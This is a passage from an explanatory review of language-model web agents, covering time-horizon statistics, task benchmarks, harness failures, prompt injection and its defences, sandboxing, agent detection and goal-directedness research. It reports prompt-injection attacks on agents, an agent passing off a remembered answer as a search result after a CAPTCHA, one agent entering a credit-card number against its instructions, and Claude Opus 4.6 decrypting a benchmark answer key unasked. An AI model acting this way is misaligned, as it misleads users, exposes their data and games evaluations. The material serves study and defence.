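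METR's data resemble the second agent more than METR's curve suggests. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated runs of the same model on the same task and found that in 83% of cases the runs all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right probabilities, this would happen about 60% of the time.

Zhao cites an analysis of the same data by Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. On average, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary horizon on METR's original tasks and 2.39 times shorter on the current ones. If each task had a constant failure rate, it would be four times shorter, because four runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of a four-hour task. If the result of every task were fixed in advance, the two lengths would be equal. The actual pattern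 of failures seems to be between these two cases.

This suggests another reading of pⁿ. If an agent can reliably meet a share p of the requirements it might encounter and can never meet the others, it will complete pⁿ of the tasks with n requirements. Longer tasks still fail more often, but each task has the same outcome on every attempt. Retrying, which helps when failures are due to chance, won't help an agent that can't operate a kind of menu the task requires.

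Zhao uses pairs of runs to test whether the risk of failure falls during a task. If it does, a model's chance of succeeding twice at a given length should be no higher than its chance of succeeding once at double that length. In METR's original data, the chance of succeeding twice was higher for all five leading models, which counts against a falling risk. The newer data are less clear. It was higher for three of the five leading models Zhao could test in the same way, but for none of ten when he included only tasks that people had actually timed.

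The test also relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as that the runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. Even if these hold, the result could mean either that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on or that tasks that take people longer are harder for the model per minute.

To tell these apart, an experimenter has to run the same task at several lengths. Zhao lists *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) among the controlled experiments that study this directly. The researchers prompted both standard models and models that think before answering with a synthetic task designed to test long execution. In such a task, a researcher can also plant an error partway through and see whether the model repairs it or makes more errors because the first one is in its context.

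Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each METR task from the results of 26 models. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Increasing the length of tasks a model can complete from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both improvements look the same on METR's chart.

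### How far to trust the horizons

METR's chart ends in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos, estimated at 16 hours or more. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. The uncertainty is large for earlier models too. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces the figure for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7.

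The 80% horizon is less certain still, and its value depends on how it is defined. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) distinguishes success on a task of average difficulty for its length from success on a randomly chosen task of that length. In the comments, one of METR's researchers compared the results for a model he took to be Opus 4.5. The horizon was about 110 minutes under Moss's first definition and 5 minutes under the second, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had obtained roughly double METR's values using the second definition. He suspected that Moss had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

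The data give almost no indication of the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. According to Ord, this horizon is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's, and the two curves fit the results about equally well. METR thinks measuring it would take around 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths.

These horizons also apply mainly to software tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. A 12-hour horizon for programming is therefore a poor guide to the length of browser tasks an agent can finish.

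### Two-hour tasks with 25 requirements

Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, tested agents on 110 tasks that they estimate would each take a person more than two hours. The agent finds information on the live web and turns it into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck in Google's online office programs. In one task, it must make a presentation on the history of video games for 12-year-olds. The title must be in large, bold, dark-orange text, and each of the five sections needs a reliable source, with a citation in the lower left and a credited image on the right. A program checks about 25 such requirements per task, using a model for those that need judgement.

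The best agent was Comet, Perplexity's browser, running Claude Opus 4.7. It met 64.7% of the requirements but completed only three of the 110 tasks (2.7%), all of them text documents.

If the requirements were independent, we would expect even fewer complete documents. With p = 0.647 and n = 25, pⁿ is about one in 50,000. Even if all 25 document tasks had been as short as the shortest, which had nine requirements, we would still expect less than one complete document, so successes evidently cluster in certain tasks.

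A single mistake can also cause many failed checks. Of the 124 checks that Comet failed on the structure of its files, 84 came from one task and its variants, for which it made a slide deck without the requested arrangement of slides. The agent did not follow one constraint in a long instruction, and every check that depended on it failed. Counting each failed check as a separate error would make the agent look much more error-prone than it was.

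Grading errors can also add up over many requirements. If the checks wrongly rejected 3% of the requirements that an agent had met, more than half of perfect files with 25 requirements would fail (only 0.97²⁵, or about 47%, would pass). The checks agreed with an expert in 82 of 100 sampled judgements, so the completion rate may be somewhat too low. However, the researchers made a correct file for every task and fixed the checks until it passed.

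Gill and colleagues think agents have more trouble presenting information than finding it. They judged one of Comet's decks practically unusable because it was so visually messy, even though it met 59% of its requirements. Comet passed 83.2% of the checks for exact values but only 65.2% of the layout checks. However, it passed just two-thirds of the checks on the information it had retrieved, barely above its overall rate. These made up more than a quarter of all checks, so failures to find the right material were also common.

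### The right decision and the wrong click

Han's study of his own web agent shows that failures can often begin outside the model. The misplaced clicks described in the previous section are the clearest case. Retrying would not have helped, because the harness made the same error every time.

Other controls failed silently. The browser draws the options of some drop-down menus outside the page, so they never appeared in the agent's screenshots. In one task the model clicked the same menu nine times and then gave up. Han solved this with a command that sets the option directly.

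False reports of success are harder to detect, because the agent stops and gives an answer. In one run, an early version of the agent encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and answered from memory instead of from the site. The invented answer mentioned in the previous section is another example. A user who saw only the answer could not have known, in either case, that it didn't come from a search.

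The harness could also report a successful action as a failure. It checked only the main page for changes, so when a click worked inside an embedded frame, it reported that nothing had happened, and the model abandoned the action.

Han sorted his 100 practice tasks by their best result over all his runs. The agent answered about 55 correctly, and another 29 had the unreachable sites or mismatched reference answers already described. He attributed about ten of the remaining failures to controls the agent couldn't operate and to tasks his setup ruled out, such as those that require typing in an address. Only three came from a wrong decision or from not finding the right path. This count understates how often the agent made bad decisions, because a task counts as correct even if the agent got it wrong several times and right once.

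### Errors that stay in the context

Some mistakes make later ones more likely. Han's model occasionally ended its reply with a special marker, the kind that separates turns in a conversation. The harness typed the marker into the website's search box along with the query, and the search found nothing. The harness also copied the reply into the history, so the marker kept reappearing in later steps. In one case the model identified the problem but kept writing the marker until it ran out of steps.

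The marker appeared in only 15 of 305 attempts, but 12 of the 13 that Han could score failed. That is a success rate of 7.7%, compared with 41.7% for attempts without the marker. Difficult tasks might also be more likely to produce markers, so the comparison does not prove that the markers caused all the extra failures. Still, one bad reply raised the chance of another, so this risk rises during a task.

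Missing memory explains many loops, but Han's agent, like ReAct's, also repeated itself when its whole text history was in the context. Han picked ten tasks in which the agent was stuck repeating an action that did nothing, and had the harness add a note each time that the page had not changed. The model's thoughts mentioned the notes, but it kept repeating the action. All ten tasks failed again, taking 400 steps in total, as before. Han then switched to hard limits on how often the agent could use certain commands.

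## What goes wrong when an agent acts on the live web?

Most of the failures described so far don't depend on anyone being dishonest. On live sites, an agent also reads text written by people who may want it to do something its user didn't ask for, and its mistakes can affect real accounts.

### Reading and obeying

In the Ashby Road Library example, the model received the user's task and the town council's page as text in one context. Let u be the text from the user and w the text from the web. The model's next action a then has probability π(a | u, w). To use a page, the model must let w change this probability, as "October to April only" did in the example. An instruction in w can change it in the same way. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such input "mixed-trust" because one stream of observations can contain the user's intentions, ordinary page content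 and an attacker's text.

Developers can label the text that came from a web page and train the model to give it less authority. The model is then less likely to obey instructions in that text, but it still might. An agent also can't ignore every instruction on a page. For example, an agent renewing a user's library book should follow the library's instructions to enter a card number and press "Renew". The model has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and it may have to do so from text that a stranger wrote to mislead it.

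OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses "prompt injection" to mean instructions that someone plants in outside material, such as a web page, to make the model do something its user didn't request. Suppose a visitor to the library's page leaves a comment asking AI assistants to recommend the Harbour Café. If the agent gives the right opening hours and then recommends the café, the injection has worked. That would do little harm, but an agent with access to someone's email or bank account could do a great deal of harm. According to Fortune (2025), after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the browser's agent.

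### The same model in six harnesses

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in each of six open-source harnesses against 505 attacks on mock websites. The attacks were 160 harmful user requests, 158 prompt injections, and 187 cases of deceptive design, such as misleading pop-ups or unnecessary form fields.

An attack can fail because the agent resisted it or could not operate the page. To tell these apart, the researchers paired each attack with a harmless task that needed the same skills. For example, they paired an attack meant to trigger a download with a plain request to click the download button. If the agent failed at both, they left the attack out of the results.

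Overall, 32.6% of the remaining attacks succeeded. The table shows the percentages for two of the models, and for prompt injections across all seven.

| Harness | All attacks, GPT-4o | All attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 | Prompt injections, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 42.6 | 31.1 | 49.4 |
| Browser Use, text | 39.1 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| Browser Use, screenshots | 35.5 | 25.1 | 40.6 |
| Agent-E | 16.2 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
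| Skyvern 1.0 | 38.1 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 57.1 | 22.4 | 39.8 |

With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded more than three times as often in the Skyvern 2.0 harness as in Agent-E. The effect of changing the model also depends on the harness. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.5 made five of the harnesses safer but Agent-E less safe.

Agent-E was also less capable and could do only 61.3% of the tasks, against 85.3% for Skyvern 2.0, so leaving out the tasks an agent could not do might distort the comparison. The gap remains when those tasks are included, with Agent-E carrying out about 12% of all the attacks and Skyvern 2.0 about 36%.

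Newer models were much better at refusing users' harmful requests but no better at resisting injections. Harmful requests succeeded 32.2% of the time with GPT-4o and 5.5% with GPT-5.2. Injections succeeded 35.9% of the time with GPT-4o, 36.5% with GPT-5.2 and 36.0% with Claude Opus 4.5. The study did not test the leading models of autumn 2026, so their rates could be lower.

The injection figures also include baseline pages with no injected text, such as a course-selection form with a credit-card field. With SeeAct, 50.0% of these baseline attacks succeeded, compared with 49.4% of attacks with explicit text. Much of the apparent obedience to injected instructions may therefore be a tendency to fill in every field. Wu and colleagues suggest that obvious attack phrases sometimes make the model more cautious than a plain form does.

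Injections succeeded 14.3% of the time against Gemini Computer Use and 16.7% against Claude Computer Use, two commercial systems tested with their own models. Both rates are about half the average for the open-source harnesses, but since the models differed too, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the harness.

### Defences and what they cost

The most dependable defence is to give the agent fewer permissions. An agent that is not logged in to an email account cannot leak messages from it, but it also cannot answer them. Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises as a result. The same click can open a photograph or confirm a bank transfer, depending on the page and the account. A developer can therefore limit the damage with a read-only account, a spending limit or a list of permitted sites, but each of these prevents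 some tasks the user might want done.

Another defence is to ask the user before the agent buys, sends or deletes anything. This takes time, and someone who has approved fifty harmless actions may approve the next without reading it. The request also has to explain what the action is for. Wu and colleagues studied web attacks that reached the last stage, when the harness turns a plan into a click or a form entry. Harnesses that used fixed rules there stopped none of them, and those that used a model stopped fewer than 5%. Each action looked ordinary on its own, and a person asked only to approve a click on "Submit" would also struggle to recognise an attack.

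A third approach, separating trusted text from untrusted text, can fail when several model calls share the work. In Agent-E, one call could include a stranger's instruction in its plan, and another could then treat the plan as an order. When Wu and colleagues also gave the planner the user's original request, the share of remaining attacks it stopped rose from 19.4% to 43.6%. In Skyvern 1.0, removing an instruction to keep to the user's goal reduced the corresponding share from 70.7% to 54.1%.

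Filtering the page made less difference. When Agent-E's model received every element on the page, the share of attacks stopped at that stage fell from 56.9% to 50.7%. Each experiment began with only 100 attacks, so a difference of six points could easily be chance.

A stricter design gives the web page to a model call that can't run commands and can return only a value of a fixed type, such as an opening and a closing time. The agent would then receive the library's hours but not the comment about the café. The instructions for renewing a book would also be lost, as would "October to April only" unless the developer had thought to include a field for it.

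Fortune reported that in December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI was more optimistic about reducing the risk through what Gizmodo quotes it as calling a "rapid response loop", in which the company looks for new attacks and quickly releases defences. OpenAI said that its automated attacks had already uncovered a new class of injection and led to an update to Atlas.

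In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people with plausible stories) more than simple commands to override the user. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases will miss a message that reads like an ordinary request from a colleague.

The comparison with scams is reasonable but may understate the problem. A fraudster has to deceive each person separately, whereas text that works on one copy of an agent may work on every copy with the same model and harness. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore only partly reassuring, and this is a reason to limit what an agent can do when an attack succeeds.

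### Running code that a model wrote

Goodside's 2022 experiment led him to recommend a sandbox. In that experiment, only the user could ask GPT-3 for destructive code, but an agent that reads the web and runs code may also write such code because of something on a page. It can also do damage without an attacker, for example by deleting the wrong folder while tidying up.

Python code normally runs with all the permissions of the account that started it. A sandbox is a separate environment, often a container or a virtual machine, with its own files and with limits on memory, time and network access. If the code destroys something, the harness can discard the sandbox and start another.

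EffGen withholds some of Python's built-in functions. This is a weaker barrier by itself, because code can often reach the same functions indirectly. It also prevents ordinary work such as opening a file.

A sandbox needs some access to the outside to be useful. The agent needs a copy of the visitor file to calculate average attendance, and a network connection to read the library's page. Using a copy protects the original from deletion, but code with an open connection could still send the data elsewhere. The developer therefore has to decide which files and connections each task requires. Chen and colleagues note that a single shell command is often easier to audit than a series of clicks but can have wider consequences.

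### The argument over WebGPT

WebGPT had access to the live web in training and in use. Its developers thought the risk was very low because the model had few commands. They worried more about later models and about training. If a model with access to forms happened to find the Wikipedia trick described earlier, reinforcement learning would probably reward the trick even if no human demonstrator had used it. They argued that developers of more capable models should meet a higher burden of proof before giving them web access, even in training.

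OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of WebGPT that access to the web during training brought new risks. Even opening a link can log a user out or delete a file, because some sites ignore the convention that requesting a page should not change anything on the site.

Critics thought OpenAI was letting an AI "out of the box", meaning out of an isolated environment. Hilton (2022), one of the project's leaders, responded in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He argued that as models improve, they need less access to cause harm, so only severe restrictions would make anyone much safer, and these would hinder research considerably. He also thought careful experiments with weak models would reveal risks while the stakes were low. But he considered training models on tasks that require real-world side effects a "bright line" that people should think carefully about before crossing.

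His critics replied that if a little access is enough to cause harm, that is a reason for tighter restrictions. They feared that others would copy the method, and that reinforcement learning on the web would reward models for acting independently where many side effects are permanent. They did not think GPT-3 itself was dangerous.

Hilton's defenders answered that a model that could do serious harm through a browser would probably find other ways to do it, including through its role inside the company that built it. They preferred giving weaker models useful access to keeping stronger models isolated. The two sides mainly disagreed about how much safety a developer gains by withholding the web, and nobody in the debate had a measurement of that.

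### Actions that nobody requested

An agent can take a harmful action without an injected instruction. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, Skyvern 1.0 had to complete a job application with a credit-card field at the end. Throughout the test, the goal in its prompt included a warning not to provide sensitive information, and at first the model refused to fill in the field. But the agent did not detect that it had submitted the form, so it kept trying. Over these attempts, the model described the field first as irrelevant and then as necessary, and finally entered the card number.

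Claude Opus 4.6 also decrypted BrowseComp's answer key on two of the questions without being asked to. Claude is trained to act as an agent, so those runs don't show how often a model that is only prompted to act as one would do something similar. Whether such acts show that a model has goals of its own is a separate question.

### Websites that detect and block agents

Websites have reasons to keep agents out, including mass copying of their content, fraud and the cost of extra traffic. The traditional method is robots.txt, a file that states which pages automated visitors should not access. Compliance is voluntary, and *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites widespread violations by AI bots, as well as a finding that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular sites actively block them. Newer systems let an agent prove its identity with a cryptographic signature, but an operator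 who wants to avoid detection can omit the signature.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tried to recognise agents by their behaviour instead. They built a website for booking flights, shopping and posting on a forum, ran seven agents on it 1,000 times each, and recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. Several of the agents pasted text into fields instead of typing it, and those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keys. People typed far more slowly and less regularly. Agents also tended to scroll in sudden jumps.

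A classifier trained on these behaviours distinguished the agents from people and from one another almost perfectly. One that used only browser characteristics made many more mistakes, because several agents ran in ordinary browsers on the same computers. The behaviour-based classifier detected all seven agents, while bot detection from Cloudflare, a website security company, detected one. Kang and colleagues combined behaviour with network connection details and identified six agents with 100% accuracy in their own tests.

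Such results may not last, because the agents were not trying to hide. When Wang and colleagues asked the agents to use keystrokes on the forum, Claude typed its text instead of filling it in directly. A developer could also add longer, irregular pauses. A real site would also have a much larger share of human visitors. If 1% of visitors were agents, a detector that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of people would flag about as many people as agents.

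Blocking also affects people who use agents for ordinary tasks. When Walmart's site blocked natbot, the user could see it happen in the browser window. But someone who reads only an agent's final answer may never find out about a block, such as the CAPTCHA that stopped Han's agent.

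## Does a prompt make a language model an agent?

By Willison's definition, a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal is an agent, and natbot qualifies. People who accept this can still disagree about what "to achieve a goal" means, because the phrase covers three separate questions:

- Does the whole system, meaning the model, prompt and harness together, behave as if it pursued a goal?
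- If it does, does the goal belong to the model or only to the text and code around it?
- Does the prompt create the ability to pursue a goal, or does it draw out an ability that the model already had?

A system can behave as if it has a goal even when the goal came from someone else. For example, a thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees, but whoever set the dial chose that temperature.

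### Leo Gao's design of 2020

In August 2020, ten months before Shameem's AirPods demonstration, Leo Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, explained how to build an agent around a model like GPT-3. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do.) He wrote that GPT-3 by itself has no memory of past interactions and can't follow goals. But he thought that a good enough predictor of text must contain a model of the world. Once its grammar is nearly perfect, it can improve its predictions only by getting facts, people and consequences right. A program could then draw on this knowledge by asking questions:

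1. A person sets a goal, such as getting as many paperclips as possible.
2. The program describes the current situation and asks the model to list things one could do.
3. It describes an imagined series of actions, such as spending $100 on the cheapest paperclips on eBay, and asks how many paperclips that would yield.
4. It repeats this for many series of actions, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search, and averages the results for each possible next action.
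5. It chooses the action with the best average and asks the model to break it down into smaller steps.
6. The model translates the steps into code, shell commands or key presses, and the program carries them out.
7. The program converts whatever comes back, such as a web page, into text. The model adds a summary to a written record of the agent's state and removes old entries to make room.

Programmers have since built most of these parts. Koh and colleagues' web agent comes closest to steps 2 to 5, although it opened real pages instead of using the model to predict them. Natbot and ReAct left out the search and carried out the command the model wrote.

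This difference affects whether the goal belongs to the model or to the program around it. In Leo Gao's design, ordinary code compares the estimates and picks the largest. If a programmer changed "largest" to "smallest", the same model would help the program get rid of its paperclips, so nothing in the model has to favour paperclips. Natbot has no code that compares outcomes, so any pursuit of the objective has to come from how the model continues the prompt.

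Leo Gao called his design a thought experiment and said GPT-3 was not good enough at predicting consequences. His biggest assumption was that larger models would be. He argued that a goal-pursuing system is possible, and his argument would hold even if the model itself had no goals.

### Imitating a writer who has a goal

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) offers an explanation of why a model would continue natbot's prompt with a sensible command. What people write depends on their beliefs and purposes, so a model can predict the rest of a document better if it infers these from the document's beginning. Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these affect the next words much as the writer's own state would.

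Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements (A), some believe another (B), and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, whose type is not stated. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles and then had it write more. About a third of the new articles fitted an A author, a third fitted a B author, and the rest mixed the two sets. After five statements, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A articles, it wrote A statements 89% of the time. The network can therefore write like someone with consistent beliefs, even though it has no consistent beliefs as a whole.

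Full-sized models show a similar effect. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of true answers from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained facts about the test questions, so the prompts must have changed how the model used what it had already learned.

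On this account, natbot's exemplars look like the record of someone who is good at finding things online, and the model predicts that person's next command. Doing this well requires the model to represent the person's goal, but not to share it.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) contains an early version of this idea. It compares GPT-3 to "a superposition of authors", since the model's probabilities cover every way anyone might continue the text. A good prompt rules out the continuations the user doesn't want. For example, if a prompt asks for a translation and then gives one French sentence, GPT-3 may write another French sentence, because the passage to be translated could be longer. The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, and a 2023 paper on role play by Murray Shanahan and colleagues turned this kind of observation into a general account in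 which the model produces a character and the character is what acts. In this account, the character's goal lasts only as long as the text supports it.

Andreas thought a robust agent needed more than imitation, and he listed long-term memory, planning, and continuous perception and control as missing parts. Harnesses now supply some of these through notes and tree search. This fits Beren Millidge's comparison of a model in a harness to a computer, in which the model is the processor, the context is its working memory and the prompt is a program in ordinary language. Asking whether the model is an agent would then be a bit like asking whether a processor is a spreadsheet. The comparison is limited, though, because a processor does exactly what each instruction specifies, whereas GPT-4 applied WebArena's instruction for impossible tasks to many possible ones.

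### The case for familiar patterns

A sceptic can explain the same behaviour without inferred goals. The training text contains many instructions, logs and worked solutions, and given a new task, the model may find a similar sequence and fill in the new names. Its behaviour looks purposeful as long as that sequence happens to lead to the goal. In Verma and colleagues' tests on the household game, success collapsed when the exemplars showed another type of task, which partly supports this explanation.

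Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, cite other findings that support the sceptics. Several benchmarks found that language models lacked critical planning abilities, and a study of dialogue found that they did not pursue any goal of their own or steer a conversation towards an outcome. Everitt and colleagues also raise the possibility that language models aren't best understood as agents, citing a 2025 article in *Science* by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues that describes large models as cultural and social technologies.

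If the sceptical view is right, the model should follow the familiar sequence even when it leads away from the goal, and an experimenter can check whether it does.

### Two criteria for agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as the view that a system is an agent if we can usefully understand its behaviour as trying to optimise an objective, regardless of what happens inside the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a matter of degree, based on how accurately we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular objective.

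Kenton and colleagues object to criteria that consider only what a system does. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a device designed to do so, but nobody would call the rock an agent. The rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider. Their criterion is that agents "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way".

They illustrate it with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The chance of getting the cheese after choosing right is

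pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 after choosing left. If someone lowers q to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change should go left. It should also go left if q stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so slippery that p falls to 0.25.

A further step is to identify the mouse's goal. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

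A thermostat fails the test because it won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process pass when taken together. Kenton and colleagues treat a program trained by reinforcement learning the same way. It generally fails once training has fixed its policy, but passes if its training is counted as part of the system.

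The weights of a prompted model are also fixed, but its case is less clear. The harness supplies a description of each command and returns the results, so the commands can change while the weights stay the same. Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on what "policy" means. If the policy is the function π(a | c) from the first section, it hasn't changed, because only the context c is different. If it is the rule the model follows under a given prompt, a new description of the commands can change it. MacDermott and colleagues raise this kind of objection to Kenton and colleagues' method, which they say can find an agent in one description of a system and none in an equivalent description. For a prompted model, the second reading seems fairer, because Kenton and colleagues accept that a human can be told of changed consequences in ordinary language, and a model can be told in the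 same way through a prompt.

### Three changes to the library agent

We can apply both criteria to the agent that looked up Ashby Road Library's Sunday hours by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If the system aims at the answer | If it follows a routine |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for the phone number instead | It looks for a contact page | It opens the page of opening hours |
| The town council's site is down | It tries another source | It clicks the same link again |
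| No program runs the commands, and the prompt says so | It writes that it can't look up the hours | It writes a search command anyway |

Agents often pass the test in the first row. The same GPT-4, with the same general prompt, attempted all 812 WebArena tasks, and knowing the task helps a good deal in predicting what it would do. It therefore meets the intentional stance's criterion to some degree. Since nobody altered the model between tasks, this is also fairly strong evidence that the goal comes from the prompt. A sceptic can reply that different words trigger a different routine.

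Blocking a route is more revealing, because a routine that used to work now fails. According to Everitt and colleagues, psychologists draw a similar distinction, regarding behaviour as goal-directed if it depends on its outcome and as habitual if it is relatively insensitive to the outcome's value. Web agents show both kinds of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 found an unintended route to two BrowseComp answers, while Han's agent repeated useless actions even after the harness showed that the page had not changed. This mixture is a reason to prefer MacDermott and colleagues' graded measure to a yes-or-no verdict.

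A stricter version of the same test would change what the commands do. The tester could tell the model that `click` now returns to the previous page and `back` opens a link. A system that chooses commands for their effects should then use each command where it previously used the other.

If the harness is removed without notice, the model will probably invent the page and the answer. This is an unfair test of the model because the causal test requires that the system be aware of a change, which is why the prompt in the third row has to mention it. But the unannounced removal does show that only the model and the harness together can look up the hours.

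The result of the causal test also depends on whether the system includes the people who built it. Friedman would have rewritten natbot's prompt if he had learned that a button worked differently. So natbot and Friedman together pass the test even in cases where natbot alone fails, just as the thermostat and its designers do.

### Does a model use all the ability it has?

An agent can miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it or because it doesn't use the ability. To separate these, Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their measure is

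GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A weak model can therefore score 1 by fully using the abilities it has.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of up to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate a single block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy to calculate R*.

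For example, suppose that two of five blocks chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the two tallest total 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to reach 17.3 cm but its towers average 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.65.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the length of the context did not explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

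The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, so the measure seems to capture something stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did far worse than its measuring skill allowed.

These results partly support the view that the whole system pursues its goal, but they don't settle whether the goal belongs to the model or the prompt. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would compete with measuring carefully. The results are also old, and the researchers had to leave out models trained to reason at length because these often invented the environment's replies.

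### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested the sceptics' prediction more directly in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a whole grid as text and prompted it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The main experiment used 300 grids that varied in size and number of walls, and the model tried each one ten times.

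The researchers then mirrored and rotated the grids, among other changes that kept the difficulty the same. None made a significant difference to performance. Mirroring a grid is like moving the mouse's cheese, because a step to the right may now lead away from the goal. The model adjusted its steps accordingly rather than merely repeating the same route.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes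 overrode the goal in the prompt.

So the sceptics are partly right, since a familiar pattern did pull the model away from the shortest path. But in the grids without a door, the model left the key alone 83% of the time and reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, which is hard to explain if it was only following the pattern.

Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity, because behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system lacks a goal or has a mistaken picture of the grid. They trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from that activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The researchers attribute many of the errors to an imprecise internal map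 rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That inference is weaker than it looks. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so even a random wrong move would often be right on a slightly different map. The model's moves also matched the real grid better than the reconstructed one, at about 87% against 82.5%. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they intervened in all layers at once. The probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses that information to choose its moves.

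### Choosing the worse action

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity contains an estimate of how good each action is. They used two Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B, all prompted to act in a loop. One environment was a small grid in which the agent could observe only the neighbouring squares. The other was WebShop, the simulated shop.

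The researchers estimated how good it was to click on a product by letting the model continue from that point 40 times and averaging the results. They trained a simple probe to predict which of two products was better from the model's internal activity before it acted. The models picked the better product about half the time, while the probe identified it at least 80% of the time. The probe was right and the model's choice was wrong in 39.8% to 43.9% of cases, depending on the model. The model's choice was right and the probe was wrong in no more than 12.7%.

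The contrast was sharper in the grid. In 34.2% to 58.3% of cases, the probe was right but the model moved the wrong way. The reverse happened in fewer than 2% of cases.

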